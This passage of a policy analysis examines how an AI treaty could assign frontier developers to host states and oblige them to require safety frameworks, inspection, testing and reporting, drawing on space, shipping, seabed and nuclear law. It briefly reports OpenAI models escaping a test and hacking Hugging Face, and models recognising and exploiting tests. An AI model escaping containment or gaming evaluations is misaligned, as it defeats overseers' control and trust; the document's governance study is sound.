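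The Seoul text matches developers to states by where they are headquartered. The people who decide whether to train and release a model usually work at headquarters, so the state can question them or order them to stop. The US Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic covered only foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the company disabled both models for all customers the next day, according to the Miami Herald. One government's order thus ended access for customers everywhere. Anthropic is also incorporated in the US, however, so this does not prove that having its headquarters there would have been enough.

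The headquarters test leaves out countries where much of the research happens. Google DeepMind has its main office in London, but its parent Google is in California, so the United Kingdom would not be its host state. The Information's *Google Cloud and AWS Shine in Big Tech's Quarterly Update* reported in April 2026 that Cohere, a Canadian signatory, would buy the European developer Aleph Alpha with money from a German backer. Canada would remain the host even if much of the work moved to Germany. The Seoul text also does not define "headquarters," so a company could give that title to a small office in a lenient country while its managers stayed where they were.

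The country where a company is incorporated, or legally registered, is easier to establish because an official can look it up. But this test can produce odd results. Although Alibaba runs its business from Hangzhou, its parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, a British overseas territory, so the United Kingdom could be answerable for one of China's largest AI developers. A company could also escape the test by paying lawyers and filing fees to reincorporate elsewhere, without moving any engineers.

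The place of training is harder to fake. Large data centres are visible, need a lot of electricity and take years to build, and the state where they stand can send inspectors or cut the power. But developers often rent computing capacity, so that state may not know what is running there. It also has little time to act, because the ten thousand chips in the earlier example would reach 10²⁵ operations in about a month, after which the developer could copy the model out and train the next one elsewhere. If a developer split a run between data centres in two countries, it would be unclear which country was the place of training.

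The location of the model weights is the weakest of the five tests. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and could be sent abroad in less than half an hour over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. Companies also keep copies in several countries to serve customers quickly, and anyone can download a model whose weights are public. The test is useful for deciding who must guard a particular copy against theft, but if it were used to assign developers to states, a developer's state could change from one day to the next.

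A place-of-sale test covers any developer that sells to a country's customers, wherever it is based. New York's RAISE Act uses a version of this test. It applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A company can avoid the test only by leaving the market, which would be expensive in the EU but might cost very little in a small country. The test misses models that a company uses only internally, which California's law treats as a separate risk. It would also make almost every country a host state for the most popular developers, with none clearly in charge.

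### Satellites and ships

Space law has dealt with private companies since the 1960s. During negotiations on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for states, while the United States wanted to let companies operate there too. The compromise, Article VI, makes states internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", including those of private operators, which require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". The treaty does not define "national activities" or the "appropriate" state. Many governments have filled the gap by licensing both launches from their territory and launches by their own companies abroad.

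A separate rule determines who pays for damage. Under Article VII and the Liability Convention of 1972, a "launching state" is one that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility. Several states can qualify at once. When Rocket Lab, a US company, launches a satellite from New Zealand, New Zealand qualifies because of its territory and the United States because of the company, and the customer's state arguably qualifies too. The state that suffers damage can claim the full amount from any of them, and the state that pays can recover a share from the others. Selling the satellite in orbit does not end a launching state's liability. The launching states agree which one will register the object.

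When states share responsibility for a company, it is harder for the company to escape supervision by going abroad. In 2018 the US company Swarm Technologies launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after US regulators had refused permission. The regulators feared that the satellites were too small to track. India was a launching state, but the United States still considered itself responsible for supervising Swarm, and the company agreed to pay $900,000.

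For AI, the equivalent would be to make both the state where a developer has its headquarters and the state where it trains its models responsible. This would be harder to enforce than the space rules because training runs, unlike rocket launches, are not public events. Even in space, there has been only one formal claim under the liability convention, which Canada made after Cosmos 954, a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite, scattered debris over its territory in 1978. Canada asked for about six million Canadian dollars and received three million. That case involved a state's own satellite and a single launching state, so nobody knows how well several states would share liability for a private company.

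Shipping law takes the opposite approach and assigns each ship to one state. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship has the nationality of the state whose flag it may fly, and that state must control the ship's technical and social conditions. Each state sets its own terms for registration, so many owners choose a flag for its low taxes and fees or its rules on crews. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage, and companies in Virginia run two of those three registries.

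The convention requires a "genuine link" between ship and state but does not define it. In the 1999 *M/V Saiga (No. 2)* case, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that other states could not use the lack of such a link to challenge a ship's registration. A 1986 UN convention would have required flag states to have a real part in owning or crewing their ships, but too few states joined for it to enter into force. An AI treaty that assigned developers to states by place of incorporation, or by an undefined "headquarters", would invite the same behaviour.

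Some open registries have good safety records, partly because ships have to call at ports. Port authorities inspect foreign ships, share the results and detain unsafe ones, so a weak flag state does not give an owner complete freedom. States where developers sell their models could play a similar role, but only for models on the market.

### One developer, four states

Suppose a developer has its headquarters in state A, where its parent company is also registered. It trains its model in a rented data centre in B and stores the weights there. A subsidiary registered in C designs the training methods, and its customers are in D. The table shows which state would answer for the developer under each test.

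| Test | Host state | When there would be two or more | When there would be none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | A | The text does not say whether the parent or the subsidiary is the developer, so C may count too | A has not joined the treaty |
| Incorporation | A | The subsidiary in C also counts as a developer | The parent re-registers in a state outside the treaty |
| Place of training | B | The company splits the run between B and another state | The company rents chips outside the treaty |
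| Location of weights | B | The company keeps a copy in D for faster service | The company moves every copy to a state outside the treaty |
| Place of sale | D | The company sells in other countries as well | The company uses the model only internally |
| Rule modelled on launching states | A and B | Always, if both have joined | Neither A nor B has joined |

If A, B and D have all joined, the headquarters test clearly makes A responsible, and A is also the state best placed to influence the company's decisions. If A stays out, the same test leaves nobody responsible, even though B and D are willing. The rule modelled on launching states still makes B responsible in that case. Its disadvantage is that when all three join, A can assume that B is watching the data centre while B assumes that A is watching the company.

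A better rule would name a lead state and keep another in reserve:

> The host state of a frontier developer is the party in which its senior management decides on training and release. If no party meets this test, each party in which the developer trains a model is a host state. A state remains responsible for models trained while it was the host state until another party accepts responsibility in writing.

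The first sentence resembles the "effective management" test that tax treaties have long used for companies with ties to several countries. Changing a registered address would not satisfy it, but managers who meet online from three countries would still cause arguments about where a company is managed. The last sentence borrows from space law, under which a launching state remains one permanently, so that a company could not change which state answers for it by moving after a controversial release.

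The reserve rule might make B answerable for a foreign company because B rented out some buildings. B would need data-centre operators to tell it who their large customers are, and might prefer not to join. A gap would remain if A and B both stayed out. D could set conditions for selling the model on its territory, but it could not supervise how the company built it.

### How many host states there would be

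If a developer's headquarters determined which state answers for it, the host states would be the six countries where the Seoul signatories are based. The United States would answer for eleven developers, China for three, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates for two each, and Canada and France for one each. For France, the text would also have to allow the European Union to join, because the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

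A definition based on compute or capability would bring in companies that never signed. METR's list of signatories does not include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent or Moonshot AI from China, or Apple from the United States. They might not all meet the definition, but if they all did, there would be 26 developers, 20 of them American or Chinese, and still only six host states.

Choosing the place of training instead would probably not spread responsibility much further. The UN panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. These machines are also used to serve customers, so the shares are only a rough guide to where training happens. But the panel found that companies in those two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models. Whichever test the drafters choose, most of the duties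 would fall on the same two governments, and the terms of entry into force would have to reflect that.

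## Writing a duty on host states to require safety frameworks

Of the three options, only a host-state duty would oblige governments to change what their companies have to do. If the duty is worded only as "shall require safety frameworks", a one-page law with no regulator to enforce it would satisfy it. The drafter also has to settle what a framework must contain, who can inspect the developer, who tests the models and what happens to a company that ignores the rules. The closest precedent is deep-sea mining, where private companies also do the risky work and states are responsible for them.

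### Private miners and their sponsors

The seabed beyond national waters belongs to no state. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, its minerals are the common heritage of mankind, and a company that wants to mine them needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority. The company's state of nationality must also sponsor it, and if another state or its nationals effectively control the company, that state must sponsor it too.

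Nauru, a Pacific island state with little more than 10,000 people, wanted to sponsor a mining company but feared that an accident could cost more than it could ever pay. It raised the problem at the Authority, whose Council put three questions to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) on 6 May 2010, as ITLOS's *Responsibilities and obligations of States sponsoring persons and entities* records: what sponsors have to do, when they are liable and what measures they must take. The Chamber answered unanimously in ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). This advisory opinion is not binding, but it is the fullest judicial account of how a state answers for a private company under a treaty.

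The convention gives sponsors a "responsibility to ensure" that miners follow the rules. The Chamber read this as an obligation of conduct that requires sponsors "to deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost". The effort required depends on the danger, so extracting minerals requires more care than exploring for them. Measures that were adequate one year may also fall short later, as knowledge improves. A sponsor also has to act on plausible signs of danger when the scientific evidence is still insufficient. If the same rule applied to AI, a host state could not wait for proof before acting in cases like Anthropic's inconclusive tests for biological risk.

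The Chamber held that these efforts must include laws, regulations and administrative measures that are "reasonably appropriate" for making companies comply, and that the sponsor must keep them under review. A contract between the state and the company is not a substitute, because outsiders could not enforce it against the state and might never see it.

Sponsors also have what the Chamber called direct obligations, which apply regardless of what the miner does. These include assisting the Authority and making sure that victims of pollution can seek compensation in the sponsor's courts. A state that neglects one of these obligations cannot defend itself by showing that it supervised the company well.

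A sponsor is liable for damage only if the claimant proves that the sponsor failed in its own duty and that this failure caused the damage. Suppose the same rules applied to AI, and a developer violated its safety framework and caused $2 billion of damage but could pay only $1.2 billion. If the host state had a suitable law and enforced it diligently, the victims would not recover the other $800 million. If the state had never inspected the developer, and the victims could prove that an inspection would have prevented the harm, the state would presumably owe them the $800 million. If they could not prove this, the state would owe them nothing, even though it had broken its duty. The Chamber recognised this gap and suggested a trust fund to fill it. In AI cases the gap could be wide, because the developer and the state would hold most of the evidence about what an inspection would have found.

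Nauru's worry also raised the question of whether poorer sponsoring states should face a lower standard. The Chamber decided that they should not, unless a specific rule allows it. Otherwise, it warned, companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries in poor ones to escape strict regulation, creating sponsoring states "of convenience", like the flags of convenience in shipping. One exception is the precautionary approach, which states apply "according to their capabilities". The Chamber added that developing states should receive help, including training. Drafters of an AI treaty would do well to copy this approach. The six current host states can all afford a regulator, but a lower standard for poorer countries would give developers a reason to move there.

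AI differs from mining in two important ways. A state can avoid responsibility for a miner by declining to sponsor it, in which case the company cannot mine. AI developers generally need no such permission, so a treaty would have to make the host state responsible automatically. Miners also follow detailed rules that the Authority writes and sponsoring states enforce. No international body writes rules for frontier AI, so the treaty itself would have to include more detail.

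### Strict and lenient wording

The table gives two versions of each element. Most real texts would end up somewhere between them.

| Element | Strict wording | Lenient wording |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | "shall require by law" | "shall take appropriate measures to promote" |
| Content of the framework | "covering at least the topics in the annex" | "covering the risks that the developer considers severe" |
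| Authority | "may enter premises, question staff and test models" | "may receive frameworks and reports" |
| Evaluation | "an independent body shall test each model before release" | "the developer shall disclose any outside testing" |
| Penalties | "fines in proportion to worldwide turnover, and suspension of the model" | "such penalties as the state considers appropriate" |

The lenient legal basis would let a government rely on agreements with its companies. It can make these agreements quickly and revise them when the technology changes. A government whose parliament is unlikely to pass an AI law could still join the treaty. But agreements bind only the companies that sign them, and they would not be enough under the seabed standard. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found that most ways of managing AI risk were still voluntary, although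 a few jurisdictions were starting to make some of them law. The strict wording is better here, with a deadline that gives parliaments time to act.

The drafter also has to decide whether a state or provincial law can satisfy the duty in a federal country. It should if it covers every frontier developer in the country. If it does not, the national government has to cover the remaining developers, since it is the party to the treaty.

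### What the framework must contain

Drafters could reuse the list of topics in California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they approach ten topics, according to the text in AGORA. The topics include thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside assessors, the response to safety incidents and the risks from models used only inside the company. Developers must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

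But a description can be very thin, and a company that uses no outside assessors can just say so, as it can under paragraph VIII of the Seoul text. The law also penalises a developer that fails to comply with its own framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The annex to a treaty should therefore require specific content, not just a description of the developer's approach.

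The case for lenient wording is that companies know more than governments about managing these risks, and that a detailed annex could soon be out of date. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that the law relies on companies to design suitable practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the companies' claims. One aim of this approach is to produce better evidence for later rules. It is a sensible way to begin if public bodies are able to check those claims.

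A common minimum could also become the maximum if legislatures copy one another's compromises. While SB 53 was in the California legislature, its sponsors dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly analysis. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the law was weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. Governor Gavin Newsom then presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York rewrote its law to match California's more closely, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois also has a law on frameworks and incident reporting.

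Minimum requirements can also rise. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked for a tougher version in August 2026. The company changed its position only after its own models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face.

Seabed law sets minimum international environmental rules and lets sponsoring states set stricter ones. An AI treaty can do the same, but this would not stop a national government from using the treaty to override stronger local laws. California's SB 53 bars cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and federal law can override it. If the United States joined a treaty, Congress could pass a statute that met the treaty's minimum and overrode California's law. A clause against weakening existing protection, like the one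 in the constitution of the International Labour Organization, would help. Under that clause, a new labour convention does not affect national laws that are more favourable to workers.

### An authority that can look inside

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and summaries of the risks from internal use of models, normally every three months. The attorney general can sue. But the act gives neither an express right to enter a developer's offices or test a model, so they depend largely on what developers and whistleblowers tell them.

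The definition of a critical safety incident limits what they hear about. It covers deaths and injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone might well fall outside all of these. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier and broader bill, SB 1047.

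An authority that only receives documents costs little to run, and companies are less likely to resist it. An authority with inspection powers could also check whether a company follows its framework, which is the main reason to have an authority. Strict wording is most valuable in the provisions on inspection powers, but only if the state hires people who can use them.

Many states might pass the required law but do little to enforce it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information up to 31 August 2026 to assess how prepared 24 countries were for frontier AI risks. More than half had fairly stable laws, policies and ethical rules. Only seven had comparable arrangements for the organisation, resources and political will to carry them out, and about a quarter had them for reporting incidents. The contributors included employees of Chinese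 developers such as Alibaba and MiniMax, and the assessment could not cover what states do out of public view. Even so, its finding that laws are more common than the means to enforce them is unsurprising.

Due diligence already requires a government to enforce its law, but other states would struggle to prove that enforcement had been lax. Proving it would be easier if the treaty made some enforcement tasks direct obligations that anyone can check, such as inspecting each developer at least once a year and publishing the number of qualified staff. A government could still send inspectors who ask only easy questions, but review by other states, which the reporting option covers, would make that more embarrassing.

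Inspections also raise a secrecy problem, because a full framework may reveal how a company guards its weights or which safeguards users have managed to get around. SB 53 lets developers redact the published version to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A treaty could also guarantee the authority access to the full text.

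Collecting companies' safety documents would make the authority an attractive target for spies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no AI company's security was then likely to stop organised cybercriminals, and few regulators could expect to do better with smaller budgets. The most sensitive documents could stay at the company, where inspectors would read them. The treaty should also state that a host state need not pass the documents to other governments. Without that assurance, neither the United States nor China is likely to let its authority collect them.

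### Who tests the models

A developer that tests its own model has a financial interest in the result. Under strict wording, an independent body would test each of the most capable models before release and before the developer uses it extensively in its own business. Under lenient wording, the developer would only disclose whether outsiders had tested it. California chose disclosure, and a large developer's report on a new model must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved.

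The EU asks for more. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, commits signatories to independent external evaluation of models with systemic risk. Companies are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

That second exception reflects a shortage of testing capacity. In the World Internet Conference assessment, fewer than 40% of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits. If every host state demanded independent tests at once, developers might wait months for an evaluator or hire one with little experience. Passing a test is also weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, since models increasingly recognise tests and, as Bengio and colleagues report, exploit loopholes in them.

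Neither problem is a good reason to leave testing to developers, whose own tests have the same weakness. A treaty could start by requiring outside tests of models that have crossed a threshold in their developer's framework, and of a random sample of the others so that a developer could not avoid scrutiny by reporting that no threshold had been crossed. States with few experts could accept test results from another party's institute. The authority should choose the evaluator, even if the developer pays, because an evaluator that depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

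### Penalties

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold for large developers, and a far smaller share for the biggest ones. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. Fines for several violations could add up to more, and a lawsuit would damage a company's reputation, but the fine alone is unlikely to make a company delay a valuable release.

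Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability or order a recall. These powers may matter more than the fine, because paying a fine does not make a dangerous model safe.

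States differ in how they punish companies, and the seabed opinion leaves the choice of measures largely to them. A treaty that set specific penalty amounts would also take a long time to negotiate and soon become outdated. The OECD's convention against bribery requires penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", which lets each state set the figures but gives other states a standard to invoke. For AI, a drafter should add the power to suspend a model. Otherwise, a host state could comply by imposing fines that its developers treat as a business expense.

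### A draft clause

The illustrative clause below does not come from any existing treaty or proposal. Its time periods are placeholders for negotiators to replace.

> 1. Within 18 months of joining, each host state shall require by law that every frontier developer for which it is responsible, including any that it owns, publish and follow a safety framework covering at least the topics in the annex.
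>
> 2. Each host state shall name an authority, independent of frontier developers, with the staff and legal powers to obtain documents, question employees and test models. The authority shall inspect each developer at least once a year.
>
> 3. Each host state shall ensure that, before release or extensive internal use, an evaluator chosen by the authority tests every model that has crossed a threshold in its developer's framework and a random sample of the developer's other frontier models.
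>
> 4. Each host state shall provide for effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties, and for the power to suspend a model.
>
> 5. A developer may leave confidential details out of the published framework but shall give the authority access to them. No host state is obliged to pass them to another state.
>
> 6. A host state that has taken these measures and enforces them with due diligence is not in breach merely because a developer violates its framework. Parties may adopt stricter rules but shall not use this article as a reason to weaken existing ones.

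The clause does not cover compensation. Adding the seabed rules on liability would give victims a possible claim against the host state, but would also make the United States and China less likely to accept the text.

### What host states already require

EU law comes closest to the draft clause. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Code of Practice, rather than the act itself, mentions safety frameworks by name. Stelling and colleagues explain that its signatories must give the EU's AI Office frameworks that meet specified criteria. A company can refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and show that it complies with the act in another way.

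The Code requires companies to publish a summary of the framework only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Mistral AI, the only Seoul signatory based in the EU, could therefore comply with a document the public never sees. The Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital laws, postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI by 16 months, according to Tanner and colleagues. Those rules are separate from the duties on general-purpose models.

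South Korea's AI Basic Act entered into force in January 2026. Developers whose systems exceed a compute threshold, set by the government at 10²⁶ operations, must identify and reduce risks throughout each system's life, set up a way of managing safety incidents and submit the results to the science ministry. They do not have to publish a framework. The ministry can investigate and order corrections, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The threshold may be too high to cover either of the country's two Seoul signatories.

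China regulates particular AI services rather than frontier developers as a group. The World Internet Conference report lists rules on generative AI services, labels for AI-generated content, human-like chatbots and, since May 2026, AI agents. Companies that offer the public services that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and officials can inspect them. These powers are stronger than California's. But the rules on generative AI do not cover models that are not offered to the public in China, and none of these measures requires companies to publish a framework for severe risks. Chinese companies have signed a voluntary safety commitment through an industry alliance, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI have published a model framework that a future law could draw on.

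Canada does not appear to have any such law. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, leaving a voluntary code from 2023 and a safety institute without power over companies. The United Arab Emirates has a non-binding AI charter. Abu Dhabi's government runs one of the country's two signatories, the Technology Innovation Institute, so it could already order the institute to publish a framework. But under the seabed rules, even state-owned companies need a sponsoring state that meets the full standard, so the same approach to AI would still require the Emirates to pass a law.

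In the United States, the binding rules come from individual states. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, as California's SB 53 does. It also gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents, creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

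The federal government has chosen voluntary cooperation. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval, and that it does not direct officials to use the 30 days for safety tests. The Treasury and two security agencies lead the work, while NIST, the federal standards institute, only advises. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has separate agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. It is unclear whether the two processes will be connected.

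The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Amazon and Microsoft were not among them. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Auditing a company's controls is also a different job from evaluating its models.

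A future federal law could build on the accord. The accord alone would not meet the seabed standard, because it rests on agreements that a company can leave and that nobody else can enforce.

| Host state | Framework required by law | Authority that can inspect | Independent testing | Penalties | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | No | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Voluntary agreements; auditors promised by 31 December 2026 | None for lacking a framework | A federal law |
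| United States, California and New York | Yes; New York from January 2027 | California: no express power. New York: new oversight office | Disclosure only | Up to $1 million per violation; up to $3 million for repeats in New York | Testing and national coverage |
| China | No; security assessment for some public services | Yes, for public services | No general duty for severe risks | Under several laws | Severe risks and internal models |
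| South Korea | Risk management, but no published framework | Yes | No | Up to 30 million won | Publication and meaningful fines |
| France, through the EU | In effect, through the Code or an equivalent | Yes | Yes, with exceptions, for Code signatories | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Publication |
| Canada | No | No | No | None | All elements |
| United Arab Emirates | No | No | No | None | All elements |

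Seventeen of the twenty Seoul signatories are headquartered in countries without a national law that requires a framework for severe risks. US state laws cover some of the eleven American signatories. EU law also applies to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe.

### The fear of falling behind

Governments that host leading developers may object that such a duty would slow their companies while rivals carried on. The objection is weak when applied to publishing a framework or naming a responsible officer, since neither step delays a model and most leading developers have already published a framework. It is stronger for independent testing before release. If testing took 30 days and a competitor released a comparable model in the meantime, the company could lose customers, and its government might worry about losing a military advantage.

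Belfield argued in 2024 that compliance would cost little compared with developing a frontier model, partly because only a few companies could train one, and only once or twice a year. Companies now release models much more often, so testing before every release would be a heavier burden than it seemed in 2024. Requiring tests only for models that have crossed a threshold and for a sample of the rest would reduce that burden.

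His proposal also gives states an incentive to take part. An international agency would check national rules, and states without a certified system could not import the most advanced AI chips. A government that regulated its developers would then gain access to computing power instead of only losing time. Belfield acknowledged that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms made computing power less important, and Anthropic's disclosure about the training of its 2026 models is some evidence that this is happening. The import restriction would also have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and a shrinking effect on China as it learns to make its own.

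For those two governments, the better answer is to make the burdensome parts of the duty reciprocal. Each could pass its law and set up its authority straight away, while compulsory testing before release would begin only once both had accepted it. This would remove much of the competitive disadvantage, but it would let either government postpone the tests indefinitely by not accepting them.

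## Having states report on their developers

A government that does not want to regulate its frontier developers might still agree to report on them. Each host state would tell the others which frontier developers it is responsible for, which safety frameworks they have, what its authorities have checked and what serious incidents have occurred. It would not have to pass a law requiring frameworks. The other states would read the report, question the government about it and record an outcome, a process called peer review.

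A duty to report would suit the US federal government better than a duty to legislate, because it could describe its voluntary agreements without replacing them. But reporting may still require some domestic law, because officials can report on unpublished tests or incidents only if the company cooperates or they have the power to demand the information. The text should therefore oblige host states to give an authority that power, or at least to say which questions they could not answer because a developer refused to help.

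Two older treaties, on nuclear safety and biological weapons, have used state reports for decades, with quite different results.

### Peer review of nuclear power plants

The Convention on Nuclear Safety has been in force since 1996. Power companies run most of the plants it covers, but governments are responsible for the reports it requires. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body.

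A review cycle normally takes three years. For the meeting in Vienna in April 2026, reports were due on 1 September 2025, written questions from other parties by 15 December and answers by 16 March. At the meeting, the parties split into seven groups, each with a mix of countries that had large nuclear programmes, small ones and none. The groups spent five days discussing the reports and agreed a review of each country.

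According to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026), 85 of the 98 parties filed a report, 11 of them late. The 2017 meeting discussed reports from 79 countries, as World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA calls for ‘commitment and vigilance’ on safety*. In the latest cycle, the parties asked one another 5,481 written questions, about 64 for each report, and only 79 went unanswered. The groups also recorded 164 challenges and 57 suggestions, which countries are supposed to address in their next report. This follow-up is probably the most useful part of the system, because a government knows the same people will ask about the same problem three years later.

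None of the thirteen parties that filed no report has a nuclear power plant, so the missing reports probably left out little about reactor safety. The review process has more serious weaknesses. Thirty-three parties asked no written questions. Groups applied different standards when praising countries, despite checklists meant to prevent this. They also have to agree on each review by consensus, which gives the country under review a say in its own assessment. After one such review, Lithuania's regulator announced that all the participants agreed the country was properly fulfilling its obligations (VATESI's *Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety*). That may well be true, but the agreement is weak evidence for it because Lithuania's own consent was required.

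Peer review also works poorly when the parties are in open conflict. Russian forces occupy Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, and the UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) complained that the occupation prevents Ukraine's authorities from regulating the plant. The meeting recorded that one party had lost control of an installation, and other parties disagreed about how to report on the plant. The meeting had no means of settling the matter.

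The convention provides few ways to put pressure on a party that does not take part. The 2026 meeting "highly encouraged" participation and asked for more training, although the presidents of the previous two review meetings had already raised the problem.

### Yearly declarations on biology

The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its parties agreed instead to exchange information every year in declarations called confidence-building measures. The forms cover high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, scientific publications, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. They are due by 15 April and describe the previous calendar year.

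| Year | Declarations filed |
|---|---|
| 1987 | 17 |
| 1996 | 52 |
| 2003 | 35 |
| 2011 | 69 |
| 2021 | 92 |
| 2024 | 113 |

2021 was the first year in which half of the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) filed confidence-building reports, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022). The share reached a record of about 60% in 2024, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025).

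States have several reasons for not filing. Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 experts, most from national delegations, for *BWC confidence-building measures* and found that they disagreed about whether filing was compulsory. The parties had originally called the declarations "politically binding", which some governments read as an obligation and others as an invitation. The first declaration takes a lot of work, often for officials who also write the reports for several other agreements. Collecting the information is also hard to justify if hardly anyone seems to use it.

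Daniel Feakes, who heads the support unit, also said in an August 2025 briefing that in many countries the official responsible for the declaration has no legal authority to demand information from other ministries (United Nations, 2025, machine transcript). Training seems to have helped with some of these problems. The unit has run 55 training activities since 2022, and the number of parties that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025.

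Few people read the declarations. Feakes's unit surveyed about 60 participants at a workshop for national contact points, and only 7%, or about four people, regularly looked at other countries' declarations, while 29% never did. The unit has no mandate to analyse what the declarations contain, and in 2025 the filing states had restricted about 65% of them to other governments, so outside researchers could not analyse those either. More than three quarters of those surveyed thought it would be valuable to discuss the declarations together, which is roughly what the nuclear convention provides for.

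A declaration can also be false. The Soviet Union filed declarations every year from 1987 while it was running a huge secret biological weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The people Shearer and colleagues interviewed thought states were unlikely to report anything incriminating. There is still no formal procedure for querying a doubtful declaration.

For AI, missing reports might be a smaller problem than these totals suggest. According to the support unit's tables, the six likely host states all filed biological declarations every year from 2017 to 2021. All six also filed nuclear safety reports for the 2026 meeting, though China's was late. These governments have the staff to write a report, but it is less certain that the report would contain anything useful.

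### Companies already report to the OECD

Some AI developers publish their own reports through the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of large democracies began in 2023. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations developing advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting framework for developers to describe how they follow the code.

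In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) evaluated the system for Brookings, a US think tank. The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects such as identifying and managing risks, governance, labelling AI-generated content and safety research. Organisations answered in free text. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD lists participants on its website but emphasises that this is not an endorsement or certification.

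Few organisations have taken part. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed reports from 20 of them in 2025, and CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* puts the number at only 25 by 4 May 2026. The first 20 did include several of the most important developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. But *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) reports that the answers varied widely, partly because the questionnaire had so little structure. Two companies could both describe serious testing in ways that readers couldn't compare.

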